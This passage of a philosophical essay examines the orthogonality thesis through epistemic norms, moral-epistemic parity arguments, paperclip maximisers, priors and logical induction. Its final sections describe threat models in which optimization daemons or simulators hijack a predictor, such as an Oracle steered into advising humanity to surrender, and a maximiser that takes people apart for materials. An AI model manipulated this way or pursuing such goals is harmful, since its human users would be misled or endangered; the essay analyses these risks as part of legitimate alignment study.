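4. So a reflective agent that justifies factual claims accepts at least some "oughts".

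Taylor backs the first premise with probability theory. Suppose that Taylor's credence in the plate is 0.5 before looking, and that the visual system then reports a plate. If it reports one 99 times in 100 when a plate is there and once in 100 when there isn't one, the report is very informative:

Credence in the plate, given the report = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

If it would have reported a plate in either case, the report is worthless:

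Credence in the plate, given the report = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

So nobody can coherently start with a probability of 0.5 that there is a plate, expect the same visual report whether or not there is one, and become certain of the plate because of the report. But the calculation needs only an estimate of how often the visual system is right, which is an ordinary factual belief, and the "ought" comes in only with the third premise.

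Taylor illustrates the third premise with a fork. Someone who eats with a fork expects it to do its job, and in that sense applies an "ought" to it. Someone who relies on their own checking of a proof is both the user and the tool. It would be inconsistent for them to expect proper checking as the user but refuse to do it as the tool. They must either accept that they ought to check carefully or give up any belief that depends on the checking.

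Taylor uses "ought" to mean something like the set point of a thermostat, the temperature that the device acts to maintain. The word usually suggests a demand from outside the agent. In Taylor's sense, an agent believes "I should do X" if it acts to make "I do X" true. For example, a reader with a set point for interpreting symbols correctly will reread a line of a proof after noticing a misread plus sign. Taylor calls such set points "quasi-Fristonian", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes organisms as acting to make their own predictions come true.

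This makes the third premise plausible. To check a proof, a person has to read the notation, remember earlier lines and apply each "for all" to every case, and someone who wasn't trying to do these things correctly could hardly be justified in believing they had checked it. But it also makes the conclusion more modest than it sounds. A set point, like a goal, has the direction of fit of the shopper's list, since the reading has to change when the two disagree. So Taylor has found something like small goals inside the process of forming beliefs. That counts against Separability, because an engineer who removed everything goal-like from such an agent would also remove some of its ability to form beliefs. It doesn't count against Difference, because the set point and the belief it helps to produce still have different roles.

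### Cats, theorem provers and conditional advice

A cat can see a plate and step round it without knowing what its eyes are for, so it seems to have accurate beliefs without any "oughts". One could reply that the cat implicitly assumes its eyes are reliable. Critics object that one could say the same of a rock, and that the theory then doesn't change what anyone should expect to see. Taylor answers that cats probably don't reflect on their beliefs, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Taylor adds that anyone who credits a cat with beliefs should also credit it with trusting its eyes, since otherwise it wouldn't steer by them, but interpreting a rock this way explains nothing.

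Excluding cats from the argument also excludes many human beliefs. People had beliefs about plates long before anyone had heard of the visual cortex, and most of them never asked whether their beliefs had a reliable source. Taylor replies that someone who knows about the visual cortex and thinks their own is faulty should reconsider their belief about the plate. This is true, but it applies only to people who have a view about where their beliefs come from. That leaves Taylor's narrower claim that any reasonable agent able to justify its "is" claims to itself accepts some "oughts".

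Critics suspect that the narrower claim is true by definition, because words like "reasonable" and "reflective" already contain the norms. One could build a competent machine that didn't track its own consistency, and Taylor would have to call it insufficiently reflective. Taylor answers that an agent that nobody could persuade that 1 + 1 = 2 wouldn't really be making claims about integers. That works for arithmetic, because talking about numbers at all requires getting simple sums right. It is less obvious that a machine must track its own consistency to talk about plates.

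A theorem prover is a program that derives theorems from axioms, such as the Peano axioms for the natural numbers. It produces the same theorems whatever anyone wants, even when it is one component of a machine with goals, so its outputs look like "is" claims that don't rely on an "ought". Taylor replies that the program can't ask where its axioms came from, and that whoever calls its outputs "claims" is already treating it as having a job that it could fail to do. Critics answer that the program doesn't need a job, because it is a mathematical fact whether some systematic mapping matches its outputs to the theorems of Peano arithmetic. Taylor grants this, but insists that a mathematician needs "oughts" to be justified in believing that such a mapping exists for a particular program. Both seem right, because the critics are talking about the match itself, which doesn't depend on anybody following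 a norm, while Taylor is talking about checking the match, which an agent can do badly.

Another way to resist the argument is to rewrite each "ought" as conditional advice, as an instrumentalist would. "Check your proofs" becomes "if you want accurate beliefs, check your proofs", which is a factual claim about what works. On this reading, Taylor has shown only the platitude that agents who want accurate beliefs should do whatever produces them. But Taylor makes the stronger claim that an agent is very unlikely to be justified in some beliefs unless it is trying to do certain things properly. One critic compares this to discovering that people with accurate beliefs probably wear glasses. The comparison is a little unfair, since a person can do without glasses but can hardly check a proof without trying to read it correctly. A better objection is that nobody has shown that a mind needs set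 points to represent a theorem. A proof-checking program reads the notation correctly because its code allows no other reading, and it is a stretch to call that trying.

### From justified beliefs to moral facts

Taylor noticed only after writing the argument that it resembles one in moral philosophy. Cuneo (2007), in *The normative web*, uses facts about justified belief to defend moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. His core argument is short:

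1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, such as the fact that a certain belief is justified.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo then argues separately that if there are moral facts, moral realism is true.

Cuneo's targets include moral error theorists, who think that moral judgments are systematically mistaken, as astrology is. They think moral judgments imply that people have categorical reasons, which apply to people whatever their goals, and that no such reasons exist. Cuneo replies that reasons for belief are categorical too. Cosker-Rowland gives an example in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*. Two people who see a child drowning both have a reason to help, whether or not they want to, and dinosaur bones give everyone a reason to believe in dinosaurs, whether or not they want to. Cuneo argues that facts about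 reasons for belief also share other features that make moral facts look suspicious, such as fitting badly into a scientific picture of the world and being the subject of much disagreement. He defends the second premise by arguing that anyone who denies it must also accept that there is no reason to believe the denial.

Whether the parallel holds depends on what a reason for belief is. The philosopher James Lenman, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests that calling smoke a reason to believe in fire often means only that smoke makes fire more likely. On this view, A is a reason to believe B when, given some background evidence *e*:

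P(B given A and *e*) > P(B given *e*)

Smoke is evidence of fire because the two are connected, and that connection contains no "ought". Lenman imagines intelligent cows and intelligent seals who each discover an accurate book about catching fish. The cows admire the research but have no use for it, while the seals treat the same facts as guidance. He thinks facts about evidence guide people because everyone has an interest in getting things right.

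Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, uses a version of G. E. Moore's open question argument to argue that the moral and epistemic cases differ. Suppose that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Someone who agrees that a malicious pleasure is a pleasure, but denies that it is good, would then be wrong without being confused about what "good" means. So "good" doesn't just mean "pleasant". In the epistemic case, Sally sees wet streets and agrees that, on her evidence, it very probably rained, but denies that it would be reasonable for her to believe that it rained. Sally sounds confused, which suggests that "reasonable to believe" just means something like "likely on the evidence". Heathwood is a moral realist and says that he doesn't welcome this result.

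Critics have looked for cases where what is reasonable to believe differs from what is probable. Being in one's office today slightly raises the probability of dying there today, but Cosker-Rowland denies that it is a reason to believe that one will. Heathwood thinks it is a tiny reason, since it would be even more irrational to believe the same of someone who wasn't in the office. Cuneo and Kyriacou (2018), in *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, describe someone who walks into a room and seems to see a table, but doesn't notice a small placard announcing a realistic mural of one. The available evidence makes a real table unlikely, yet it seems reasonable for the person to believe there is one. Cuneo and Kyriacou suggest that reasonableness depends on the evidence a person ought to take into account, which brings back the "ought" that Heathwood hoped to remove. He answers that the unread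 placard is not part of the person's evidence. This deals with the mural, but he still has to explain, without relying on an "ought", what it is for a person to have evidence.

Cowie's *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015) poses a dilemma for Cuneo's side. If being evidence and being a reason to believe are different things, an error theorist can accept that a departure board is evidence that a train leaves at 8:25 but deny that it gives anyone a categorical reason to believe so. Someone who already denies that torture is wrong can easily deny this too. If evidence and reasons to believe are the same thing, epistemic reasons are relations of probability, which are much less mysterious than moral reasons, and the parallel between the two fails. Cowie thinks evidence and reasons to believe are different. Evidence for a claim nobody cares about counts in favour of its truth, he says,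 but he sees no reason why it should count in favour of believing it. He would therefore have more sympathy than Heathwood for a Sally who had no interest in the weather.

Cowie's dilemma also weakens the charge that denying epistemic reasons is self-defeating. A theory could be true and supported by good evidence even if nobody had a categorical reason to believe it. Cosker-Rowland objects instead that knowledge requires justification, so if there are no reasons for belief, nobody knows anything, not even that thought exists. According to Cowie, error theorists can reply that knowledge requires evidence but not a categorical reason. This changes the ordinary idea of knowledge a little, but much less than concluding that nobody knows anything.

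Error theorists disagree about how far to extend their theory. Olson (2011), in *Error theory and reasons for belief*, considers whether an error theorist has to give up reasons for belief as well as moral reasons. According to *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023), he gives up irreducible reasons but keeps those that depend on a person's aims or on the norms of a role. In *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018), Olson rejects the parallel between moral reasons and reasons for belief altogether, and explains epistemic norms by the function of belief. This is close to what Taylor says about the visual system, except that Olson doesn't think a function comes with a further "ought". Bart Streumer, by contrast, accepts an error theory of both moral reasons and reasons for belief. He argues in *Why Jonas Olson Cannot Believe the Error Theory Either* (2016) that nobody can believe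 such a theory, which would be odd but wouldn't make it false.

Defenders of the parallel reply that "oughts" are harder to remove than Olson supposes. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* gives the example of a student who wants to pass a logic exam and so has a reason to read the textbook tonight. The desire alone doesn't supply the reason, because something must also make wanting to pass count in favour of reading the book. If that favouring relation is irreducibly normative, error theorists who accept even ordinary practical reasons are accepting the kind of thing they reject. Murphy (2020), in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist*, argues that error theorists' arguments for the irreducible normativity of moral claims apply equally to epistemic claims.

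An error theorist might compromise by accepting epistemic reasons, because denying them defeats itself, while still rejecting moral ones. Cowie, in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, compares this to the way many philosophers who are suspicious of abstract objects make an exception for numbers because science can't do without them. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* compares it instead to Alice, who disbelieves in ghosts and ghouls because she thinks nothing spooky exists. If science forces her to accept ghosts, she needs a new reason to disbelieve in ghouls. Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, also replies that the parallel between moral and epistemic reasons holds if they are fundamentally the same relation. The compromise seems unstable, but Alice could keep her original reason for disbelieving in ghouls if the "ghosts" turned out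 to be draughts. Lenman and Heathwood say roughly the same about epistemic reasons, that they aren't spooky after all.

Cuneo therefore needs a reason for belief to be both more than a fact about probability and something an error theorist can't comfortably deny. It is hard to find anything that meets both conditions. Taylor's argument has a similar gap between estimating how reliable one's eyesight is and accepting that one ought to look carefully. Set points fill that gap, but they are dispositions of an agent, which an error theorist can readily accept.

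### A maximiser that asks only factual questions

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry describes a paperclip maximiser in two ways. In the simpler description, the machine ranks outcomes by number of paperclips, just as people rank them from worse to better, which raises the question of why such an intelligent machine doesn't see that the human ranking is more justified. In the description Yudkowsky regards as deeper, the machine considers only two kinds of factual question: how many paperclips would result from a given action, and which action would result in a great many. It never considers what is better or justified. It has no opinion on the value of human life, so it isn't disagreeing with anyone about that value if it takes a person apart for raw materials. When it rewrites its own code, it considers how many paperclips the new code would produce, not whether the new code is justified.

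This is a harder case for Taylor than the cat or the theorem prover, because the machine can study itself. It can estimate how often its warehouse camera miscounts, and it can replace "Should I recount?" with "Would a recount lead to more paperclips?" But it has to calculate the answer, and it can't assess every calculation before relying on it, so it has to run some routines unassessed and correct them when they go wrong. If "ought" means a set point, a machine with such routines probably has several, and Taylor and Yudkowsky can both be right. But the machine makes no judgments that something is justified, so if that is what "ought" means, it may still know a great deal about wire without any "oughts".

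A paperclip minimiser could answer the two questions just as accurately as the maximiser, so the questions don't contain the maximiser's goal. The maximiser differs because it is built to perform the action with the high number. The machine therefore consists of factual questions plus a disposition to act on the answers in a particular way, and that disposition plays the role that a desire plays in a person.

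Yudkowsky considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since a space of possible minds large enough to include some that want paperclips must also include some that think 2 + 2 = 5. He accepts that such minds are possible, but says there is no reason to think they would be as good at science as any other, whereas a machine that wants paperclips can be. He adds that an agent that thinks the sky is very probably green, but might be blue, expects to do better if it looks and revises its belief. A paperclip maximiser doesn't expect to get more paperclips by letting a sensor reading decide what it wants.

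### Whether any of these norms excludes paperclips

If Taylor's argument is sound, a reflective agent accepts norms such as preserving its memories, interpreting notation correctly, and checking proofs before relying on them. Taylor says that such norms constrain what an agent does without determining it, and that different minds and societies could have developed different webs of "is" and "ought". Taylor also says that an "ought" isn't necessarily true just because reasoning requires people to accept it. A paperclip maximiser can follow all the norms listed above, and doing so would usually help it make more paperclips.

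Some goals conflict with these norms. In a variant of one of Cuneo's examples, a man aims to always believe the worst of an acquaintance, then sees the acquaintance rescue children from a fire. The man can keep his aim, but he can't achieve it while reasoning well about what he saw. Wanting more paperclips doesn't create this conflict, because it doesn't require believing anything in particular.

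The norm closest to ethics concerns other people. Taylor imagines a mathematics professor considering slipping false theorems into journals. If earlier mathematicians reasoned as the professor does, the professor's decision to cheat is evidence that they cheated too, and that much of the mathematics the professor learned is false. In a simpler version, 100 bureaucrats keep a company's accounts one after another, without knowing their place in the sequence. Each is somewhat tempted to falsify the books but cares more about knowing how much money the company has. If they all decide the same way, anyone who falsifies the books should conclude that the figures they inherited are also false.

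Critics find these assumptions contrived, since real officials usually know roughly where they come in a sequence and don't all think alike. One critic adds that false theorems are comparatively easy to catch, so if this reasoning were the main deterrent to fraud, mathematics should have more fraud than other fields, but it appears to have less. The argument would be even weaker for a maximiser, because the choices of a machine that reasons very differently from past mathematicians are little evidence of their honesty. Where the argument does apply, it gives the machine a reason not to falsify records that it relies on, which is compatible with making as many paperclips as possible.

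Cuneo's conclusion would go further, because moral facts could concern what is worth pursuing, and one such fact might well be that turning people into paperclips is wrong. Whether recognising that fact would motivate the machine depends on whether moral beliefs can motivate by themselves. Clarke-Doane, in *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology*, gives a reason to doubt that facts of any kind could settle what it does. An agent that knows everything about what it ought to believe can still define a rival standard, ought*, that sometimes gives different advice. It ought to follow "ought", but it ought* to follow "ought*", so each standard supports itself and the agent still has to pick one. Clarke-Doane thinks that the same holds for moral standards, and that practical reasoning has to settle the choice because no further fact can. A maximiser could then agree with Cuneo about every moral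 and epistemic fact and still choose whichever action makes the most paperclips.

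## Prior assumptions that evidence cannot settle

The paperclip maximiser's starting credence of 0.4 in its new alloy depended on earlier credences about other alloys, and those on earlier ones still. Its first credences can't have come from evidence. In that respect they resemble a goal, which an agent also brings to the evidence rather than getting from it.

### Where a first prior could come from

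In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume asked why people who have always been nourished by bread expect the next loaf to nourish them too. They could suppose without contradiction that it will poison them. The fact that the future has resembled the past so far cannot show that it will continue to, because using that fact as evidence already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Hume concluded that people form such expectations by habit rather than by argument.

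An agent that starts by treating every possible sequence of events as equally likely cannot learn from past events what will happen next. Suppose it gives equal credence to each of the 2,097,152 possible sequences of 21 coin flips. If the first 20 flips land heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, and they still have equal credence. The agent's credence in heads on the last flip is therefore 0.5, as it was at the start. To learn from the flips, the agent has to begin by giving some sequences more credence than others, such as those in which one side keeps coming up.

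Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the rule "expect more of the same" doesn't determine which sequences to favour. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined in 2031 will be blue. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) gives the example of a law of nature that makes the sun rise every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. That date has passed, but the same hypothesis with a later date still fits the evidence.

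Conditionalisation can't help with this, because of how it treats rival hypotheses:

Ratio of credences after the evidence = ratio before × (probability of the evidence if all emeralds are green / its probability if all are grue)

The hypotheses that emeralds are green and that they are grue predict every observation made before 2030 equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and these observations don't change the odds between them. Anyone who is nearly certain today that emeralds are green rather than grue was nearly certain of it before seeing an emerald.

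Ray Solomonoff made the best-known proposal for what a reasoner should assume at the outset. In the 1960s, he suggested treating each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a string of observations. In the resulting prior, as defined in Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a program K bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string is the total weight of all the programs that print it. If a special clause about 2030 takes 20 bits, the grue program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the green one. According to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the prior predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a limited amount of error, though no computer can calculate it exactly.

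But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. The prior therefore depends on the choice of a reference machine, a universal Turing machine that can run any program, and there are infinitely many of these. Matolcsi imagines a friend who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. On some convoluted machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program because Bigfoot is built into the machine's language. Likewise, the grue program would be the shorter one on a machine whose basic vocabulary included "grue" and "bleen".

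Defenders of the prior point out that any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program of some fixed length. If the translation takes 100 bits, the two machines' weights for a hypothesis differ by a factor of at most 2^100, or about 10^30. Eleven independent observations, each a thousand times more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival, would outweigh that difference. This is a good answer where such observations are available. Matolcsi replies that he has to decide whether to go next door before he has unlimited evidence, and that he wants a better answer to give his friend than that some machine supports the friend's estimate.

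Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, puts the difficulty more generally. A prior held before any observation ought to represent total ignorance, but anyone who inspected Solomonoff's prior could work out which machine it used, which raises the question of where that information came from. Evolution might have built useful expectations into human genes, but if evolution is trustworthy because it works roughly as a Bayesian learner would, it too had a prior, and the source of that prior's information also needs explaining. Dai has also asked what a believer in Solomonoff's prior should say to trustworthy aliens who report owning a halting oracle, a device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. No computable world contains such a device, so the prior gives their report a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

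### Twenty heads in a row

Testable disagreements between priors usually shrink, but sometimes slowly. Suppose two agents watch a coin of unknown bias. Statisticians often describe a prior over a coin's bias with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. After some flips, the credence that the next one will land heads is:

(*a* + heads so far) / (*a* + *b* + flips so far)

An agent with a Beta(1,1) prior treats every bias of the coin as equally likely, while one with a Beta(100,100) prior is fairly confident that the coin is close to fair. Before the first flip, both have a credence of 0.5 in heads. The coin then lands heads every time.

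| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(100,100) |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 heads in 20 flips | 21/22 ≈ 0.95 | 120/220 ≈ 0.55 |
| After 2,000 heads in 2,000 flips | 2,001/2,002 ≈ 0.9995 | 2,100/2,200 ≈ 0.95 |

The second agent needs exactly a hundred times as many heads as the first to reach the same credence. A bet that wins a dollar on heads and loses three on tails is worth taking at any credence above 0.75. The first agent accepts it after three heads and the second after 201. They have the same goal and the same evidence, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake, but they act differently for nearly two hundred flips.

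David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result about such cases in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). If two agents agree about which events have zero probability, and both conditionalise on the same growing series of observations, then each is certain that the largest difference between their credences about future observations will shrink towards zero. The two coin-watchers meet this condition. An agent that began certain that the coin was fair would not, because it gives zero credence to any other bias. It would still expect heads with a credence of 0.5 after the two-thousandth head.

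The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes, and it covers only what the agents will eventually observe. Suppose two paperclip maximisers can each send a factory across a cosmic horizon, and no signal can return from the other side. The materials would make 1,000 paperclips at home, or 3,000 across the horizon if there is iron there and none if there isn't. Everything visible from this side fits both possibilities equally well. One machine has a prior of 0.5 that there is iron, so it expects 1,500 paperclips from launching and launches. The other has a prior of 0.2, so it expects only 600 and keeps its materials at home. No observation will ever make them agree about the iron, even though there is a fact of the matter. Taylor denies that intelligent agents converge mainly because the standard theory doesn't constrain the utility function or the priors over untestable propositions.

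### One rational credence or several

Perhaps only one of the two maximisers is rational. In philosophy, "uniqueness" is the view that any body of evidence permits exactly one rational attitude to any proposition, and "permissivism" is the view that it sometimes permits more. Roger White argued against permissivism in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). If a juror's evidence made it rational to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is innocent, the juror might as well take a pill that produces one of those beliefs at random. Weighing the evidence carefully would produce one of the same two beliefs, and it is hard to see why it would be more likely to lead to the true one. But nobody would accept a verdict produced by a pill, which counts against the view that both beliefs could be rational.

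Miriam Schoenfield replied in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that reasoners have different epistemic standards, and that each reasonably expects their own to lead to the truth. By the juror's standards, the evidence supports one verdict, and the pill might produce the other. So the juror has a reason to weigh the evidence, even though someone with different standards could rationally reach the opposite conclusion. White's side can ask why the juror should trust these standards over others that the permissivist also considers rational. The permissivist can answer that nobody can assess standards without using some. That seems true, but it is a little uncomfortable for a juror who knows that a different upbringing would have led to the opposite verdict.

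Defenders of uniqueness must also say which prior is right. The Indifference Principle spreads credence evenly over the possibilities, so its answer depends on how one describes them. In Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. Spreading credence evenly over edge lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube's edge is at most 1 centimetre, but spreading it evenly over volumes, which go up to 8 cubic centimetres, gives 1/8. Simplicity doesn't obviously settle the matter either, because how simple a hypothesis is depends on the choice of reference machine.

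Permissivists needn't accept every prior. They can agree with Matolcsi that the friend who expects Bigfoot is wrong, and still allow both 0.5 and 0.2 for the iron. This moderate view seems the most believable of the three, though nobody has specified exactly which priors it allows. On this view, part of a prior is like a goal, because rational agents can permanently differ about it.

It may not matter much for the orthogonality thesis whether one of the two maximisers has an irrational prior. They predict everything they will ever observe equally well, so greater intelligence, in Bostrom's narrow sense of skill at prediction and planning, wouldn't correct such a prior.

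### Probability as a degree of caring

Dai considers a more radical explanation, that priors resemble goals because they are partly goals already. Dai lists four things that the weights on possible worlds could measure. If only one world is real, the weights could be beliefs about which one it is. If all possible worlds are real, they could be beliefs about which one the agent is in. They could also measure how real each world is or, if all the worlds are real, how much the agent cares about each. In every case the choice of weights seems arbitrary, and Dai leans towards the last reading because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values.

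On that reading, one maximiser cares more than the other about worlds with iron beyond the horizon, but they don't disagree about iron. Their calculations stay the same, since a decision depends on each world's weight multiplied by its utility, and an observer of their choices would have trouble telling weight from utility.

A reader of Dai's essay objected that if weights are a matter of caring, people might as well care only about worlds where everything goes their way. Dai answered that thinking something still doesn't make it so, and that people don't choose their weights, just as they don't choose to assign infinite utility to everything. Dai then asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. Anyone who would refuse already cares more about simple worlds than about lucky ones. The reader called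 this a good point but added that wishing had never worked in the past. That record can't rule out the wishful prior because, as in the grue problem, a world in which wishes start working tomorrow fits the same memories.

Matolcsi adopts a version of the caring view in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), but gives mathematically simple worlds only about 0.1% of his caring. He spreads the rest over worlds weighted in other ways, such as by how dramatic or good they are. He thinks choosing a simplicity prior at the outset is "cheating", because simplicity appeals only to people who have already seen physics succeed. If a voice from a burning bush told him that this was the most just of all possible worlds, and full of miracles, he wouldn't want to reply that he had already decided to care only about simple ones.

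Observation prevents most of the very strange behaviour that this seems likely to produce. The world around Matolcsi looks simple, with objects falling at the same rate and no dragons. Someone who sees such a world can affect the simple worlds directly. They can affect the others only if something contrived is true, such as a deity in the most dramatic world raising its heirs in a dull one. Matolcsi gives such stories a weight of 0.1%, then divides it by four because they are so unnatural.

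Influence through simple worlds = 0.1%

Influence through all the others ≈ 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4 ≈ 0.025%

So about 80% of his influence on what he cares about is in the simple worlds, though he initially gave them only a thousandth of his caring. He raises the figure to about 99% after further adjustments, mainly because nobody knows how to help the other worlds. He says these numbers are "kind of made up", but they show how weights that measure caring can respond to evidence much as ordinary credences do. The observations change which worlds his choices can affect without changing his preferences among them.

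The main argument for the caring view is that it tolerates arbitrariness, but this is weak support because credences can be arbitrary too, like a guess about the number of beans in a jar. The view also requires all possible worlds to be real. If only one is real, the maximiser that expects iron beyond the horizon and finds none has made an error about the world, while an agent that merely wants more paperclips has not. Dai also acknowledges that the view adds another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

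### Sensors, priors and goals

Priors also seem to be stable in the way goals are. Arbital gives the example of an agent that believes the sky is green. It wouldn't choose to rewrite itself to believe that the sky is blue, because it would consider the new belief false. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser wouldn't choose to want something else, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky grants that, by default, all Bayesian priors are equally stable under reflection.

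If the coin-watchers' first flip lands heads, the Beta(1,1) agent assigns a credence of 0.67 to heads on the next flip, and the Beta(100,100) agent assigns just over 0.50. Each considers the other's forecast less accurate than its own, so neither would agree to swap priors, but both would be glad to see more flips.

Yudkowsky thinks this eagerness for data distinguishes priors from goals, since an agent has no similar motive to let a sensor reading decide what it wants. He adds that updating needn't count as changing the prior, because an agent can keep its prior forever and plan to act differently in worlds where its sensors give different readings.

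That is a real difference between goals and the credences an agent has after looking, but it less clearly separates goals from priors. Neither maximiser can check its credence about iron beyond the horizon. Neither expects to gain anything by revising that credence, and each would pass it on, along with its preference for paperclips, to any machine it built. Yudkowsky's contrast therefore separates goals only from the testable part of a prior. The untestable part is as stable as a goal, and for the same reason. Beliefs and goals still differ, because the credence can be wrong about the iron. They are also still independent, since a maximiser and a minimiser can both have either prior. But we can't identify an agent's goals as whatever evidence will never correct, because that would include its untestable priors.

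Even without a sensor, though, an agent might discover by reasoning that two of its untestable credences contradict each other, or that one of them follows from something it already accepts.

### Betting on unproved sentences

The standard theory cannot account for such discoveries, because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant, Taylor and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require at least as much credence in a consequence as in what it follows from, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. A real reasoner starts with a credence of about 10% and has to calculate the digit to find out.

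Garrabrant and colleagues call their account of how to do this logical induction, and explain it as a stock market:

1. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence is the share's price, so a credence of 0.3 means a price of 30 cents.
2. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.
3. Traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, study the history of prices and buy or sell each day.
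4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not, judged by the outcomes that the proofs so far leave open.
5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

A reasoner that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail this test, because a trader could buy a share every day and collect a dollar for each once the proof appeared. The paper gives an algorithm that passes by pooling the traders, adding more each day, and looking for prices at which the pool would not trade. The prices of provable sentences then approach a dollar, often long before the proofs appear, and the prices as a whole approach a coherent set of probabilities.

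Some sentences are undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Shares in them never pay out, but traders can still profit from inconsistent prices. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true without proving either. If a share in one costs 20 cents and a share in the other costs 30, a trader can buy ten of each for $5. Once the prover establishes that at least one sentence is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility. To prevent this, the two prices have to rise until they add up to at least a dollar, but either 20 and 80 cents or 50 and 50 would meet that requirement. Neither price can fall to zero, because a trader could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25, and so on, accumulating unlimited shares for no more than a dollar in total.

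Taylor argues from this that beliefs and values can't be neatly separated. Two logical inductors can settle on different credences in an undecidable sentence, whereas they would converge on a fact. But those credences aren't fixed like a goal, because they keep moving towards coherence with one another. An inductor also can't set them aside in advance, since it is hard to know which sentences are undecidable. Taylor then imagines adding a symbol for utility to the language. As the inductor ran for longer, it would revise its judgments about the utility of outcomes to make them more consistent and plausible, so its values would drift in the same partly constrained way. Specifying the value-like part ahead of time would be more plausible if an agent had a fixed prior and only had to update it on logical facts. According to Taylor, researchers tried for a while to interpret logical induction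 in this way and failed.

How much this shows about goals is open to dispute. A pricing rule makes no decisions, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical and doesn't choose what to think about. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so an inductor can set every price to zero on its 23rd day and still meet the definition, provided it recovers. Critics of Taylor add that if a goal depends on an undecidable sentence, the difficulty comes from the goal itself, and the strong form of orthogonality already makes an exception for such difficulties.

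The example of the utility symbol is also weaker than it looks. An agent whose judgments of utility change as it reasons may be finding out what its goal implies, like the person in Hume's example who stops craving a fruit after learning how it tastes. Pressure towards coherence removes conflicts between judgments, and a preference for more paperclips over fewer contains no such conflict. So Taylor's argument counts against Separability for agents with messy, half-formed values, including all humans, but gives a coherent maximiser no reason to change its goal.

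### Hypotheses with goals of their own

Taylor has another argument against dividing an agent in two, which concerns attempts to build the division in. Suppose engineers give a machine a predictor, which searches vast numbers of programs for those that match its data, and a separate goal, which the machine uses the predictions to pursue. A powerful enough search may find a program that is itself an agent and predicts well because doing so gives it influence over the machine. Taylor calls such programs optimization daemons and thinks one of the traders in a logical inductor could become one.

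Paul Christiano noticed that Solomonoff's prior could be manipulated by the hypotheses it includes. Some short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could make part of their universe print exactly what someone using the prior has observed, up to an important decision, and then print whatever would lead that person to decide as the beings want. Under the prior, their output counts as one more simple hypothesis that fits the evidence.

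An earlier essay by Matolcsi, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, argues that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff's formula. He imagines an honest Oracle, a machine built only to predict. Humanity asks it whether the president will be pleased, ten years from now, with a decision to fight an alien neighbour. Based on ordinary evidence, the answer is yes, since humanity would very probably win. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulations for each real case, and it is probably in one. Whoever runs the simulations can decide what it will observe next, and would want to reward forecasts that suit their own values. If those values are closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, the Oracle predicts that surrender will please the president, and humanity surrenders. The simulators' goals have influenced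 the forecast through the Oracle's prior about where it is, even though the Oracle's only goal is accuracy.

Matolcsi doubts that the problem will have practical consequences any time soon. The argument also depends on strong assumptions about how many simulations exist. Some of Taylor's critics expect that designers could protect a predictor against such programs. A capable agent would then keep roughly the values it started with. Taylor concludes only that any workable division between beliefs and values will look quite different from the obvious one. That seems right as a warning to designers, but the failure of the obvious design is only modest evidence that every other design would fail. That failure is no evidence against Independence, because a daemon could want paperclips as easily as anything else.

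Matolcsi attributes the surrender mainly to humanity asking for a probability. A choice in the real world affects far more than the same choice in a simulation that takes little compute, so he thinks people should ask for expected values, which weight each possibility by what is at stake. But what is at stake depends on what the people asking care about, so the Oracle would need to know their values to give a useful answer.

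## What is worth investigating and representing

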